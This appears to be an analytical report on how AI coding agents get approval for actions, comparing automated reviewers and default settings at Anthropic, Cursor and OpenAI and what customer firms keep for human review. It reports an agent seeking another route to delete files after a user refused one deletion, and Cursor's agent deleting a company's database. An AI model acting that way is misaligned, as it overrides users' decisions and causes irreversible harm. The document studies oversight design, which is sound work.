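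These results suggest that a firm that can interrupt people only a few times should have them review the plan and leave most routine commands to an automated check. People have been shown to push back on plans, but they seldom push back on routine prompts. Actions that are hard to reverse are the exception. Even after changing its default, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

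Approval of individual actions also needs to be better connected to approval of the plan. If a user refuses one deletion, the agent may look for another way to delete the same files. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing a single action or ruling out an entire approach. Ruling out an approach amends the plan, so the user doesn't have to catch each new attempt.

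### Defaults at Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, introduced a similar automated reviewer in June and made it the default for new users, while existing users have to turn it on. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give much the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, so it can read a script when a person would see only the file name.

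Many commands never reach this reviewer because a list of permitted commands or a sandbox already covers them. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the commands it checks. The agent can often find a safer route by itself, and about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's large customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak describe tests on 6,122 labelled examples of ordinary work and on invented dangerous cases, but publish no detection rate. Users like having few interruptions, but buyers cannot tell from a low interruption rate how many harmful actions get through.

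Under its usual default settings in late 2025, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could edit files and run commands inside the project folder but needed approval to work outside the folder or use the network. This boundary limits the damage from a mistake without anyone having to judge each command. By July 2026, according to Anthropic, Codex also had an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode.

Cursor and Anthropic both moved default approval from a person to a second AI system within about two months. Competition may explain the timing, since a product that keeps stopping for approval looks slow beside one that doesn't, but both companies also had evidence that their users were ignoring the prompts. Salerno and colleagues describe a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions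 they could not inspect or control very well.

The new defaults may also make it harder for a developer to blame the user for approving a harmful command. With an automated check, the user agreed only to the use of the check, and the developer's own system allowed the command. The developer can still point out that it advised users to review high-stakes changes by hand.

### Which actions firms keep for people

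*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how staff at three of Anthropic's customers decide when to step in. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each comment before it goes out. His colleagues also forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, even with approval.

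At Gusto, a technology company for small businesses, Chad Kunsman switches to checking each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be, and adds that "you're still responsible for what happens." Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has given Claude Code to all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, has configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, because he doesn't want an agent to act for him when he communicates with another person.

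The three firms mostly cite errors and personal responsibility as their reasons. Before auto mode existed, Nuro's engineers also faced legal and security objections, and skipping all permission checks seemed too dangerous to allow. None of the firms mentions an insurer or customer who demanded human approval. However, Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, and people often describe their actions as a matter of judgement even when a company rule requires them.

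Messages and live systems are both risky, and a mistake in either affects people who did not choose to use the agent. Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues drew similar boundaries. They were comfortable with limited, low-risk access, but much less comfortable with sensitive data, administrator privileges, destructive actions and anything outside the task they had set.

Academic evidence from outside software is less specific. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, and found that employees increasingly supervise work they used to do. Some customer service representatives, for example, now oversee a bot's conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves. When ChatGPT first appeared, many firms restricted it because they feared unreliable answers and leaks of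 confidential data, though they did not yet have much experience of either.

Armstrong and Shah also found that employers have a lot of freedom in designing the supervisor's job. Some reviewers do tedious checks of AI output, while others interpret and troubleshoot it, which takes more skill and holds their attention better. The tedious checks resemble the permission prompts that developers click through. The most mature AI projects often relied on advice from experts close to the work, so firms may get more from those experts by having them help design the process than by having them approve each result.

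Firms are also changing who is available to review AI agents' actions. In the 66 interviews behind Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They also said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. Reduced hiring would add to the loss of experienced reviewers that Catalini and colleagues expect.

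No large survey outside software appears to have asked firms which agent actions they reserve for people and whether they do so because of liability, errors, regulation or customers. Asking what would make a firm drop an approval step would be more informative than asking why it has one, since a manager can sincerely give all four reasons for the same step. For example, a firm that would stop checking payments once an insurer covered the losses is worried about losing money, and one that would stop only if the law changed is keeping the step for its regulator.
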